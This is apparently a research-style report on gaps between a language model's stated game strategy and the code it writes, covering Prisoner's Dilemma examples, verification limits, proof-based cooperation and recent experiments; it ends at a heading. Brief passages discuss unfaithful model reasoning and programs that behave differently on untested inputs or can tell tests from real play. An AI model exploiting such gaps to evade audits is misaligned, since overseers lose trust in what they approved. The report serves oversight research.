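# Gaps between a language model's intended strategy and the code it writes

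## What an intent-implementation gap is

An intent-implementation gap is a difference between a language model's description of a program and what the program does when it runs. People now ask language models both to choose a strategy, such as when to retry a busy server or when to trust a trading partner, and to write the code that carries it out. The model often describes its plan in a few sentences before writing the code. If the code doesn't follow the plan, anyone who approved the plan and let the code run has deployed a strategy they didn't approve.

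### From the request to the behaviour

This report uses a separate term for each of four steps. The *request* is what a person asks the model to do. The *stated strategy* is the model's description, in words, of how its program should act. The *program* is the code the model writes to carry out that strategy, and the *behaviour* is what the code does when it runs.

Meaning can get lost at any of these steps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses "intent gap" for the whole distance between what a user means and what a program does, including any ambiguity in the request. The intent-implementation gap covers only the later part, from the stated strategy to the program's behaviour. A program can follow the stated strategy exactly and still be useless to the user because the model misread the request.

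Debugging calls for the same separation. *CollabCoder* (2026) describes a code-writing system that, when a test fails, prompts the model to work through its plan on the failing case and determine whether the error was in the plan or in its translation into code. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) isolates execution in another way, with models that choose moves directly. The experiment removes the opponent and the prizes, prescribes a probability for an option, and records whether the model's choices match it, so a mismatch cannot come from choosing the wrong strategy.

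A model's stated strategy is evidence of what it intends to do, but it can be poor evidence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own ways of solving problems during training, in a form their developers cannot read. A model's account of its own reasoning is also a product of what it learned. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Written reasoning can persuade a reader without meeting that standard. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. Researchers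 could see this in a map of the model's computation but not in its text.

When a program departs from the stated strategy, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may have meant what it wrote and coded it badly, or the description may never have matched the process that produced the code. Comparing the description with the code can show that a gap exists, but not which explanation is correct. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) makes a similar distinction between stated reasoning that differs from actual computation and stated behaviour that differs from actual behaviour. The intent-implementation gap is an example of the second.

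### Games played by programs

Simple games suit research on this step because a player can state a strategy in one sentence and a researcher can list the situations in which it matters. The usual choice is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors score less than two cooperators. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points a round for each player, which is also less than they would score by both cooperating. Because the players meet repeatedly, each can react to the *history*, the sequence of moves so far.

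People wrote programs for this game long before language models did. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and readers of computer magazines to submit programs to two tournaments. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both, the second against a field of 63 entries.

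In an *open-source game*, the submitted programs can also read each other's source code before they choose a move. A set of such programs is a program equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had a language model play these games by writing its strategy in words and then implementing it in Python.

The main reason to have models submit programs is that people can examine a program before it runs. When a model picks its moves one at a time, an observer sees only the moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that people can inspect and test submitted code, and in some cases formally verify it. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) also value the chance to test a strategy for safety before deployment. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*,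 Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service with a usage limit. The assistants act too quickly and too often for their users to approve each action, so users have to oversee the policy instead.

The 2026 study also describes the model's written strategy as a "statement of intent" that a human can inspect. Someone who reads only that statement learns about the program only where the two agree. The researchers checked that each program had valid syntax and ran without errors on sample histories, but they kept programs with faulty strategic logic to study what the models really produce. The faulty program in the next example would pass those checks.

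### A worked example

Suppose a model states this strategy: defect only after two defections in a row. Take it to mean that the player defects whenever the opponent's two latest moves were both defections, and cooperates at all other times. The strategy is an old one, Tit for Two Tats, which John Maynard Smith submitted to the second tournament. The open-source Axelrod library, a Python collection of strategies for the game, implements it in one line:

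`return D if opponent.history[-2:] == [D, D] else C`

C and D stand for cooperate and defect, and `history[-2:]` picks out the opponent's last two moves. Now suppose that the model writes this line instead:

`return D if opponent.defections >= 2 else C`

The second line counts every defection since the game began. Once the total reaches two, the program defects for good, however far apart the two defections were.

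The obvious trials do not expose the error. Against an opponent who always cooperates, both lines cooperate throughout. Against one who always defects, both cooperate for two rounds and defect from then on. They part only when the opponent mixes its moves. After three moves there are eight possible opponent histories:

| Opponent's moves so far | Stated strategy | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| C C C | C | C |
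| C C D | C | C |
| C D C | C | C |
| D C C | C | C |
| C D D | D | D |
| D C D | C | D |
| D D C | C | D |
| D D D | D | D |

The faulty program and the stated strategy disagree on 2 of the 8 histories, or 25%. After ten moves there are 1,024 histories. The program cooperates on the one with no defections and the ten with exactly one, and it defects on the other 1,013. The stated strategy calls for defection only on the 256 histories that end in two defections, all of which are among the 1,013. The two therefore disagree on the remaining 757 histories, or 74% of the total.

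The *disagreement rate* is the fraction of situations in which the program departs from the stated strategy. In the example, it equals 3/4 − (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ for histories of *n* moves, where *n* is at least 2. The rate is zero at two moves and climbs towards 75% as histories get longer, so a tester who tried only very short games would find nothing wrong.

The rate also depends on how much weight each situation gets. Counting every history equally is equivalent to assuming that the opponent chooses each move by tossing a fair coin. If the opponent defects at random one time in twenty, the probability of disagreement after ten moves drops from 74% to about 8%. In the 2026 study, Willis and colleagues ran each program on all 5,461 possible opponent histories in a four-player game of seven rounds. Later rounds have many more possible histories than earlier ones, and the researchers note that their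 average is most sensitive to behaviour in the final round. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compared players' moves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rules they had announced in conversation, using the histories that actually arose in play. Players who announced tit-for-tat before play followed it 95.9% of the time. That figure describes ordinary play, but it could hide a serious error in situations that seldom came up.

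The disagreement rate depends as much on how the stated strategy is interpreted as on the weighting. The Axelrod library's description of Tit for Two Tats, "defects only after two defects by opponent", fits the faulty line as well as the correct one. Another strategy in the library, Spiteful Tit For Tat, defects for the rest of the game after two consecutive defections. If the model meant that kind of permanent punishment, the same faulty line would disagree with the intended strategy on only 133 of the 1,024 ten-move histories, or 13%.

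The gap can't be detected from the score either, because the same error can raise the score in one game and lower it in another. In a ten-round game where the opponent defects in rounds one and three and cooperates otherwise, regardless of the other player's moves, the stated strategy earns 24 points. The faulty program earns 38, because it defects from round four onwards while the opponent cooperates. If the opponent is instead a Tit for Tat player who defected in those two rounds by accident, the faulty program sets off mutual defection and earns 14 points, while the stated strategy still earns 24.

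### Mistranslation, expressiveness limits and dense code

The example is a *mistranslation*, in which the model writes the wrong code for a strategy that is easy to code. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler kind of gap, in which the code omits a step. Four small models wrote C++ functions along with their reasoning. At least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, such as a test for invalid input, contained no check that an automatic search recognised, though the search was coarse and may have missed some. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B's plan led to a correct program when a different model wrote the code, but Qwen3-8B's own code from the same plan was wrong.

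Human programmers make such errors too. Champion, the program that came second in Axelrod's second tournament, is described as cooperating for ten moves, playing Tit for Tat for fifteen, and after that defecting only if the opponent has just defected, has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and fails a random draw. Knight and colleagues found that the surviving code, which is only about a dozen lines long, never sets its count of the opponent's cooperations to zero. The first match runs as described, but in later matches the count can carry over from the previous opponent, depending on the compiler. This makes the new opponent look more cooperative than it is, so Champion may not punish defections that it would punish if it worked as described. It is unclear whether the bug affected the original results.

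An *expressiveness limit* is a different kind of failure, in which no program of practical length captures the strategy, or a program does so only by replacing a judgement with a crude rule. "Stop cooperating with an opponent who is playing at random" is easy to say, but the program needs a test for randomness. OmegaTFT, another strategy in the Axelrod library, uses a counter that goes up when the opponent switches moves and also when the opponent's last move differed from the player's own, and goes down when the opponent cooperates twice in a row. The program defects when the counter reaches a threshold of eight. An opponent who strictly alternates between cooperation and defection is perfectly predictable, yet it pushes the counter past the threshold by the ninth round. If the stated strategy had included a counter with a threshold of eight, there would be no gap, because the rule would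 have replaced the judgement before the coding began.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suspect a limit of this sort in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. They suggest that the game requires reasoning about space and time that is harder to represent in programs than Tit for Tat, and that this may be why cooperative agents persisted in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Coin Game. They did not test this explanation separately.

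*Dense code* is code whose behaviour is hard to work out by reading it. It may contain no gap, but it makes an *audit*, meaning a check by reading, testing or proof before anyone relies on the program, harder, and a reader may be unable to tell whether the program matches the strategy. The Axelrod library contains a correct but dense example, a general program that retaliates N times after M consecutive defections. With N set to 1 and M to 2, it behaves exactly like Tit for Two Tats, but a reader has to follow a countdown and a compound condition to see why. Code can also contain a gap without being dense, as in the worked example, where the faulty line is short and easy to read.

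### Two measures of code complexity

To quantify density, researchers often use measures that a tool can compute from a program's text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used two. One is *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of linearly independent paths through a program's branches. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual of a tool that computes it for Python, gives the formula as the number of decisions plus one. Each `if`, loop, `and` and `or` counts as a decision.

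The faulty line and the correct line each contain one `if` and no other decision, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 2. The general program with N and M contains two `if` statements and an `or`, so its complexity is 4. A reviewer who examined only the most complex programs would check this correct program and skip the faulty one.

*Halstead effort* estimates the mental work of understanding a program from its operators (symbols that do something, such as `>=`) and its operands (the names and values they act on). Let η₁ and η₂ be the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ their total numbers of occurrences. Then:

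- volume V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)
- difficulty D = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)
- effort E = D × V

Halstead effort is higher for the correct line than for the faulty one, the opposite of what a measure of the gap should show. If we count only the condition in each line, and treat the dot, the comparison, the minus sign, the slice and the list brackets as operators, the faulty condition has two operators and three operands, none repeated, and an effort of about 12. The correct condition has five operators and five operands, one of them a repeated D, and an effort of about 99. A different counting convention would change these values, but the formula would still leave out the stated strategy, so effort cannot indicate whether the program follows it.

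## What theory says about expressing and checking a strategy in code

Most strategies have no short program, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program carries out a given strategy. Both statements are theorems, but their practical importance depends on the length of the game and on how much the stated strategy leaves implicit.

### Counting strategies and programs

In a ten-round Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a deterministic strategy (one that makes no random choices) must specify a move for every sequence of moves the opponent might have made so far. There is one such sequence before the first round (the empty one), 2 before the second, 4 before the third, and so on up to 512 before the tenth, for a total of 1,023. The player's own past moves don't increase this count, because the strategy and the opponent's moves determine them. The strategy can either cooperate or defect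 after each sequence, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible strategies, a number with 308 digits.

There are far fewer short programs than strategies. A program is a string of bits, and fewer than 2ᵏ strings are shorter than *k* bits. Even if every string shorter than 1,003 bits were a working program with its own strategy, there would be fewer than 2¹⁰⁰³ such programs, enough for less than one in a million of the 2¹⁰²³ strategies. The choice of programming language matters little. As Shane Legg notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), it changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because one language can simulate another with a program of fixed length.

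At ten rounds the result doesn't matter in practice, because a program can store all 1,023 answers in a 128-byte table and look up each move. But the table doubles with every extra round. At 40 rounds it takes 137 gigabytes, and at 1,000 rounds no conceivable computer could hold it. In long games, nearly every strategy is therefore too large to express in any program a computer could store.

### Strategies that are short in words

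People and models don't pick strategies at random from this enormous set; they state them in a sentence or two. As with programs, there are fewer than 2ᵏ texts shorter than *k* bits, so a strategy that fits in a sentence belongs to the tiny minority with a short description. If the sentence describes copying, counting or comparing moves, as a description of Tit for Tat does, the program will be short as well.

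The reply fails when the strategy's wording uses concepts that the code lacks. "Defect against hostile opponents" is four words long, but a program has only a list of moves and some operations on it, so someone has to choose a test for hostility. Two reasonable tests are whether the opponent has defected in more than half of the rounds and whether it defected in both of the last two. After ten moves, these tests give different answers on 316 of the 1,024 possible histories, or 31%. Neither test is a coding error, because the stated strategy doesn't specify which to use. "Fair" is ambiguous too. It could describe an opponent that defects no more often than the player or one that never defects first, and an opponent can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

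In principle, such a strategy can be written as a program. Suppose a fixed procedure, such as a particular language model run without randomness, decides for every history whether the opponent is hostile. That procedure and the four words together are a program for the strategy. The program must include the whole procedure, which for a large language model means billions of numerical parameters, while the sentence can leave it out if the reader already has it.

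### Strategies that predict the opponent

Another phrase that is easy to say is "work out what the opponent will do next". Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem about programs for this job. A *predictor* in his sense reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next symbol. It learns to predict a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The proof has four steps:

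1. Take any predictor, and write a second program that runs it on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its guess.
2. The predictor is wrong about the resulting sequence at every step.
3. The second program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
4. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this contrary sequence must have a complexity above *n*. The predictor must therefore be about *n* bits long or longer.

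The theorem holds even with unlimited computing time and data. Its bound is also close to the best possible, because Legg shows that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits can learn all sequences of complexity up to *n*.

If the zeros and ones stand for cooperation and defection, the theorem applies to strategies that model an opponent. For any program that tries to predict its opponent, there is an opponent program of about the same length whose moves it always predicts wrongly. In an open-source game, that opponent could copy the predictor from the text it is given. Legg extends the conclusion to agents that act in an environment and learn from rewards, since they have to predict the results of their actions. If a model writes "anticipate any opponent" and then submits thirty lines of Python, there must be some opponents the program can't predict. Unless the stated strategy names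 those opponents, it claims more than the code does.

A simple program can still predict some complex opponents. For example, a program that always guesses "cooperate" will eventually be right about an opponent that plays a long random opening and then cooperates forever. Legg also proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Opponents that answer in reasonable time all meet that condition in a long game. The obstacle is the predictor's running time. Before its guess at step *n*, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, which at step 30 comes to more than 10¹⁸ steps. The theorem also guarantees only eventual success, which may not come within a game of ten rounds.

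Practical programs therefore look for particular patterns, such as a run of defections. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025) describe two further difficulties with inferring a strategy from past moves. Opponents revise their strategies while being observed, so their old moves can mislead. Each player's guess about the other should also include the other's guess about it, and so on without end. A program has to stop at some depth, but a phrase like "anticipate the opponent" doesn't specify that depth.

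### Programs that call a language model

A program can avoid choosing a test for hostility by asking a language model during play:

`return D if ask_model("Is this opponent hostile?", opponent.history) else C`

If `ask_model` sends the question and the history to a language model and returns a yes or no, this line follows the four-word strategy almost literally. But a reader can tell from the line only that a model will answer the question. The program's behaviour depends on the model and its settings, which the operator of the service can change without editing the program.

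Glass (2026) takes this design further in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, arguing that if a program sends the opponent's code to an AI agent and acts on the agent's summary, the program layer is "vestigial" and the players might as well submit their strategies in prose. Glass ran a tournament with nine strategies, each written as a short prose document. In each round, one strategy controls a sum of money, and a language model reads both players' documents and decides whether that strategy would share the sum or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 ordered pairs, including each strategy against itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then judged the same pairs.

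All three models agreed on 76 of the 81 decisions, but 18 of the 81 belonged to strategies that always share or always take, which leave nothing to interpret. The models split on 5 of the other 63, or 8%, each time over a borderline classification. In one case, the strategy shares with opponents showing "reciprocal cooperation norms", and the models disagreed on whether an opponent that merely adapts its decisions to the other player counts. In all five cases, the same strategy text led to different behaviour depending on which model read it.

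Some behaviour in the tournament could not have been predicted from the nine documents. One strategy shares exactly when the other player would share with it. When it meets a copy of itself, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with the text. The model chose sharing, which Glass calls "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". In eight other rounds, a cybersecurity safety filter wrongly blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering, and an older model decided instead.

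A designer can also use the model's judgement before play and keep it out of the running program. In the method Lin and colleagues propose, a language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using game scores and automatic test results. The program that plays is ordinary code, so any vague judgement has already become a fixed rule that a reader can at least see and question.

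### Unreadable code

Lin and colleagues, like Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, prefer code to neural networks because people can inspect it. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), however, conclude in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that writing a strategy as a program does not guarantee that anyone can interpret it. They describe a neural network as a program too, written in a small language whose instructions add layers and nodes.

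Ordinary Python allows the same thing on a smaller scale. The table of answers for a ten-round game fits into one number of 256 hexadecimal digits, and a single line can play from it:

`return [C, D][TABLE >> index(opponent.history) & 1]`

Here `index` converts the history into a position in the table, and the rest of the line reads the bit stored there. The line has no branches, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1, lower than either line in the Tit for Two Tats example. The line can implement any of the 2¹⁰²³ strategies, and a reader can't tell which one without decoding the number. If a model produced such a table from the stated strategy "be firm but forgiving", the program would be executable and easy to test, but nobody could confirm by reading it that it was firm or forgiving.

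### Rice's theorem and exhaustive testing

No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it follows a stated strategy. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

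No tool can always determine whether a program plays Tit for Tat. Suppose one could. Take any program, M, and write a new one that runs M to the end and then plays Tit for Tat. The new program plays Tit for Tat only if M stops, so we could use the tool to determine whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

The theorem leaves room to verify particular programs, and it doesn't apply to bounded games. If a deterministic program sees only the history, and the rules count a late answer as a defection, a tester can run it on every possible history and compare each move with the stated strategy. The difficulty is the number of histories. The last column of this table assumes a computer that checks a million of them a second:

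| Rounds | Opponent histories | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 second |
| 40 | about 10¹² | 13 days |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁷ years |

Reading the code can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The correct Tit for Two Tats line uses only the opponent's last two moves, so a tester who sees this needs to check only seven situations, including those at the start of the game, and the result holds for a game of any length. Reading the table lookup doesn't reduce the number of tests. The tester also needs to know the right move for each history. A second program can supply it for Tit for Two Tats, but for "defect against hostile opponents", even the ten-round game would require a person to judge each of 1,023 histories.

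When a full check is out of reach, testers try a sample of inputs. Sampling works better against honest mistakes than deliberate ones, because honest mistakes aren't arranged to avoid the test cases. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider players who can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. They prove that if players don't choose their programs at random, the stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. For the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on a known set of inputs allows the same kind of swap, because the program can behave differently on every other input. Such testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from real play.

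A mathematical proof covers all inputs at once, but a proof isn't always possible. Legg shows that in any consistent formal system, claims of the form "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*" become unprovable once *n* is large enough, even when they are true. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. If a model described its opponent-predicting program in those terms, the description could be correct but impossible to verify.

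### Programs that read each other

In an ordinary repeated game, an error in a program matters only if play reaches a history on which the program departs from the stated strategy. When programs read each other's code, the opponent responds to the code rather than the intended strategy, so a faulty line can change how the opponent plays from the first move, even if the situation that line covers never arises.

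The best-known program for a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with shared source code cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so the outcome can depend on wording. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and trace it to J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee. Moshe Tennenholtz used the same construction in 2004 to introduce program equilibrium. With the payoffs used so far, two copies of CliqueBot earn 3 points each. If one player switches to any other text, the opponent defects and the switcher earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

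Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that one extra comment in the code is enough to break this cooperation, and that a C++ version and a Python version will defect against each other. Suppose that two models both state the strategy "cooperate with anyone who follows the same strategy as I do" and implement it by comparing program texts. Both will defect unless their programs match character for character, even though each program's comparison is correct.

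The fault lies in replacing "the same strategy" with "the same text", which is a limit on what code can express. By Rice's theorem, no program can check in general whether another program behaves as it does, so some substitute is unavoidable. A list of accepted texts would cover more programs, but as Barasz and colleagues note, somebody has to decide in advance which texts belong on it.

### Cooperation by proof

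A better substitute is to look for a proof about the opponent's behaviour. *FairBot*, which Barasz and colleagues study, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that when two FairBots play, each looks for a proof about the other's behaviour rather than its syntax. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express claims about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

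It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, which suggests that both searches fail and both programs defect. In fact they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and write □P for "P has a proof". The argument runs as follows:

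1. By the first program's rule, □B implies A. By the second program's rule, □A implies B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies A and B.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this case: if the system proves that □P implies P, then it also proves P.
4. With "A and B" as P, the system proves that both programs cooperate. Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

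This argument doesn't depend on how the programs are worded. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues also prove that FairBot and a wider class of similar programs respond identically to any two opponents that provably behave alike. These programs treat two correct implementations of the same strategy as the same opponent, which CliqueBot can't do.

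The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The original FairBot may search through proofs of any length, which no computer can finish. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches. It implies that a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to *k* symbols also cooperates with itself if *k* is large enough. For cooperation between differently written programs, his theorem also requires the limit on proof length to grow with the length of the opponent's program. But the number of possible texts grows exponentially with *k*. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 symbols, and a program must rule out all of them before it defects for lack of a proof.

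Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as finite but "computationally impractical". They prove theorems about what such programs would do, and never run the matches between them. Their proofs are about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and AI models wrote most of them.

It can be harder still to prove that a search will fail. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would earn 5 points instead of 3. A refinement called *PrudentBot* avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot's search finds nothing, which can't be done in Peano Arithmetic alone. PrudentBot therefore needs a stronger system for this part, one that adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. Duclaux and colleagues show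 that when searches are bounded, a proof that a search failed may have to be longer than any proof the search considered. How much longer is an open problem, and the outcomes of some matches depend on it.

These programs are also a clear example of dense code, since they are only a few lines long but hard to interpret. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do against each other. Without hints, all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives further examples of designs that seem bound to defect against each other but cooperate, and the reverse.

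They left open what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates plays one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues settled this four years later. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof, so the two must make opposite moves. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the second cooperates. Someone who approved the second program because it sounded generous would have missed that the first always exploits it.

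Proof-based programs also do well only against some opponents. Barasz and colleagues note that no program does best against everyone, because an opponent can punish any feature of a program's text. And most programs aren't written to make proofs about them easy. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code went so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The organisers of a follow-up tournament instead provided a built-in way to simulate the opponent.

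## Game experiments in which a model states a strategy and then codes it

In three papers from 2025 and 2026, language models described thousands of game strategies in words and then turned each description into a program. Measuring the gap between intent and implementation requires such pairs, but none of the papers reports how often the description and the program disagree. They report the programs' average behaviour, scores and complexity instead. Two of the papers also print some programs in full, and some of these programs differ from what the models wrote about them.

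### Hand-repaired strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Willis and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each request named an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and used one of three styles. The Default style described the game and asked for a strategy. The Refine style had the model criticise its first answer and rewrite it. The Prose style described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, then had the model adapt its answer to the game. The researchers collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and style, 450 in total.

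ChatGPT-4o then wrote the Python code for every strategy, including Claude's. Using one coder throughout made sense because the experiment wasn't a test of coding ability. But half of the programs were written from Claude's strategies, so they can't be used to measure how well a model codes its own. Where Claude's description was ambiguous, ChatGPT-4o had to choose an interpretation.

The researchers also removed some of the mismatches between the stated strategies and the code. When a program had a bug, they fixed it by hand if the model's intention was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated a new one. The paper doesn't report how many of the 450 strategies they repaired or replaced. Replacing strategies may have biased the collection towards ones that are easy to code, since the model's intention is harder to recover when a strategy relies on a vague judgement.

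To check that the programs showed the requested attitudes, the researchers ran tournaments of 1,000-round matches. With the Default style, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% of rounds against its cooperative strategies, which cooperated in 37% of those rounds and in nearly all rounds against each other. On average, then, the requested attitude affected the programs' behaviour.

The 26% cooperation rate is an average, so individual strategies may differ widely from it. All 25 aggressive programs could have cooperated about a quarter of the time, or 20 could have cooperated 7.5% of the time while the other five always cooperated because of a coding error. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every aggressive strategy behaves aggressively. In later experiments they drew a strategy at random for each match to model the typical behaviour that a prompt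 produces.

The check also compares behaviour with the attitude in the request, not with the model's own description. Against aggressive opponents, Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated more than its cooperative and neutral ones did. This may not be a mistake, because some of the aggressive strategies deliberately try cooperation after several rounds of mutual defection. A program can therefore follow its description while contradicting the requested attitude. A program that always defects would also pass as aggressive even if its description called for occasional attempts at cooperation.

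In some tournaments, noise reversed each move with a probability of 10%. When Claude's cooperative strategies played each other, noise lowered their average payoff from 2.99 points a round to 2.07, while ChatGPT-4o's fell only from 3.00 to 2.62. The paper treats the larger drop as a weakness in Claude's strategies, but it could also come from the code that ChatGPT-4o wrote for them. Without noise, cooperative programs almost never face a defection, so a mistake in the code that responds to defection would have little effect on the score.

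### Unrepaired strategies from three models

The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues comes closer to measuring the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies and then coded the ones they had described. The requests specified a Collective or a Selfish attitude, using four synonyms for each, such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". Each model produced 512 strategies per attitude in each game, for a total of 9,216. The researchers set the models to low reasoning effort to save money, so the code may be worse than these models could have produced.

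Most programs ran at the first attempt. If one crashed, the model wrote another from the same description. The researchers kept programs with faulty strategic logic, so the collection should contain mistranslations about as often as these models make them, except for those that cause a crash.

The programs played three games, each with a cooperative and a selfish move:

- In the Public Goods Game, players keep one unit or contribute it to a pot, which doubles and is shared equally. In a group of four, each contributed unit returns only half a unit to the contributor but adds one unit to the group's total.
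- In the Collective Risk Dilemma, everyone receives two units if at least half of the players contribute. Those who don't contribute keep an extra unit.
- In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest a shared stock with restraint or intensively. If everyone harvests a full stock intensively in the same round, it never recovers.

Willis and colleagues argue that having the model describe its strategy before coding it makes the results depend less on its coding skill. Some dependence remains, because every measurement comes from running the programs. If Gemini's programs cooperate less than Claude's, Gemini may have described less cooperative strategies, or its code may be less cooperative than the strategies it described.

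### The behavioural fingerprint

To compare the programs, the researchers recorded how each one responded to all 5,461 histories of a four-player, seven-round game. Players learn only how many of their three opponents cooperated in the previous round, so each extra round multiplies the number of histories by four. Because some programs make random choices, the researchers ran each history 30 times and recorded how often the program cooperated. The list of 5,461 cooperation rates is the program's *behavioural fingerprint*.

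The table gives the average cooperation rate over all 5,461 histories, with Collective programs first and Selfish programs second:

| Game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 68% / 8% | 39% / 14% | 67% / 9% |
| Collective Risk | 79% / 19% | 70% / 22% | 91% / 24% |
| Common Pool | 51% / 28% | 33% / 12% | 67% / 15% |

Collective programs cooperated more than Selfish ones in every case, so both kinds of prompt had the intended effect on average. However, the averages mostly reflect the final round, because it accounts for three quarters of the histories. In the Public Goods Game, Gemini's Selfish programs cooperated far more than the other models' Selfish programs in every round except the last, but the averages differ by only five or six percentage points.

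The researchers also measured how distinct the two groups were by dividing the distance between the average Collective and average Selfish fingerprints by the typical distance of a program from its own group's average. The result was 2.0 for Claude in the Public Goods Game but only 0.6 for Gemini in the Common Pool Resource game. In that game, Gemini's programs typically differed from their own group's average by more than the two averages differed from each other, so an overseer who knew the prompt would learn little from it about how a particular program behaves.

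In the Common Pool Resource game, programs from the prompt word "collective" unexpectedly behaved more like the Selfish programs than like those from the other three Collective synonyms. This happened with all three models. The models may have understood the word differently in this game and described different strategies, or they may have described similar strategies and coded them differently. The fingerprints can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the written descriptions could.

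Someone could get a disagreement rate by writing a reference program from the description alone and comparing its fingerprint with the original program's. For strategies that use chance, 30 runs give only a rough estimate. If a program cooperates with 70% probability, the measured rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a coded 60% could easily be mistaken for a stated 70% on any one history. Pooling histories that fall under the same rule would reduce this error.

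The short game also can't expose every fault. One of Claude's Collective programs has a separate rule for when between 10% and 25% of the opponents cooperated. With three opponents, the only possible shares are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so this rule never applies in the fingerprint. It does apply in groups of 16, one of the sizes in the main experiments.

### Six printed programs and their summaries

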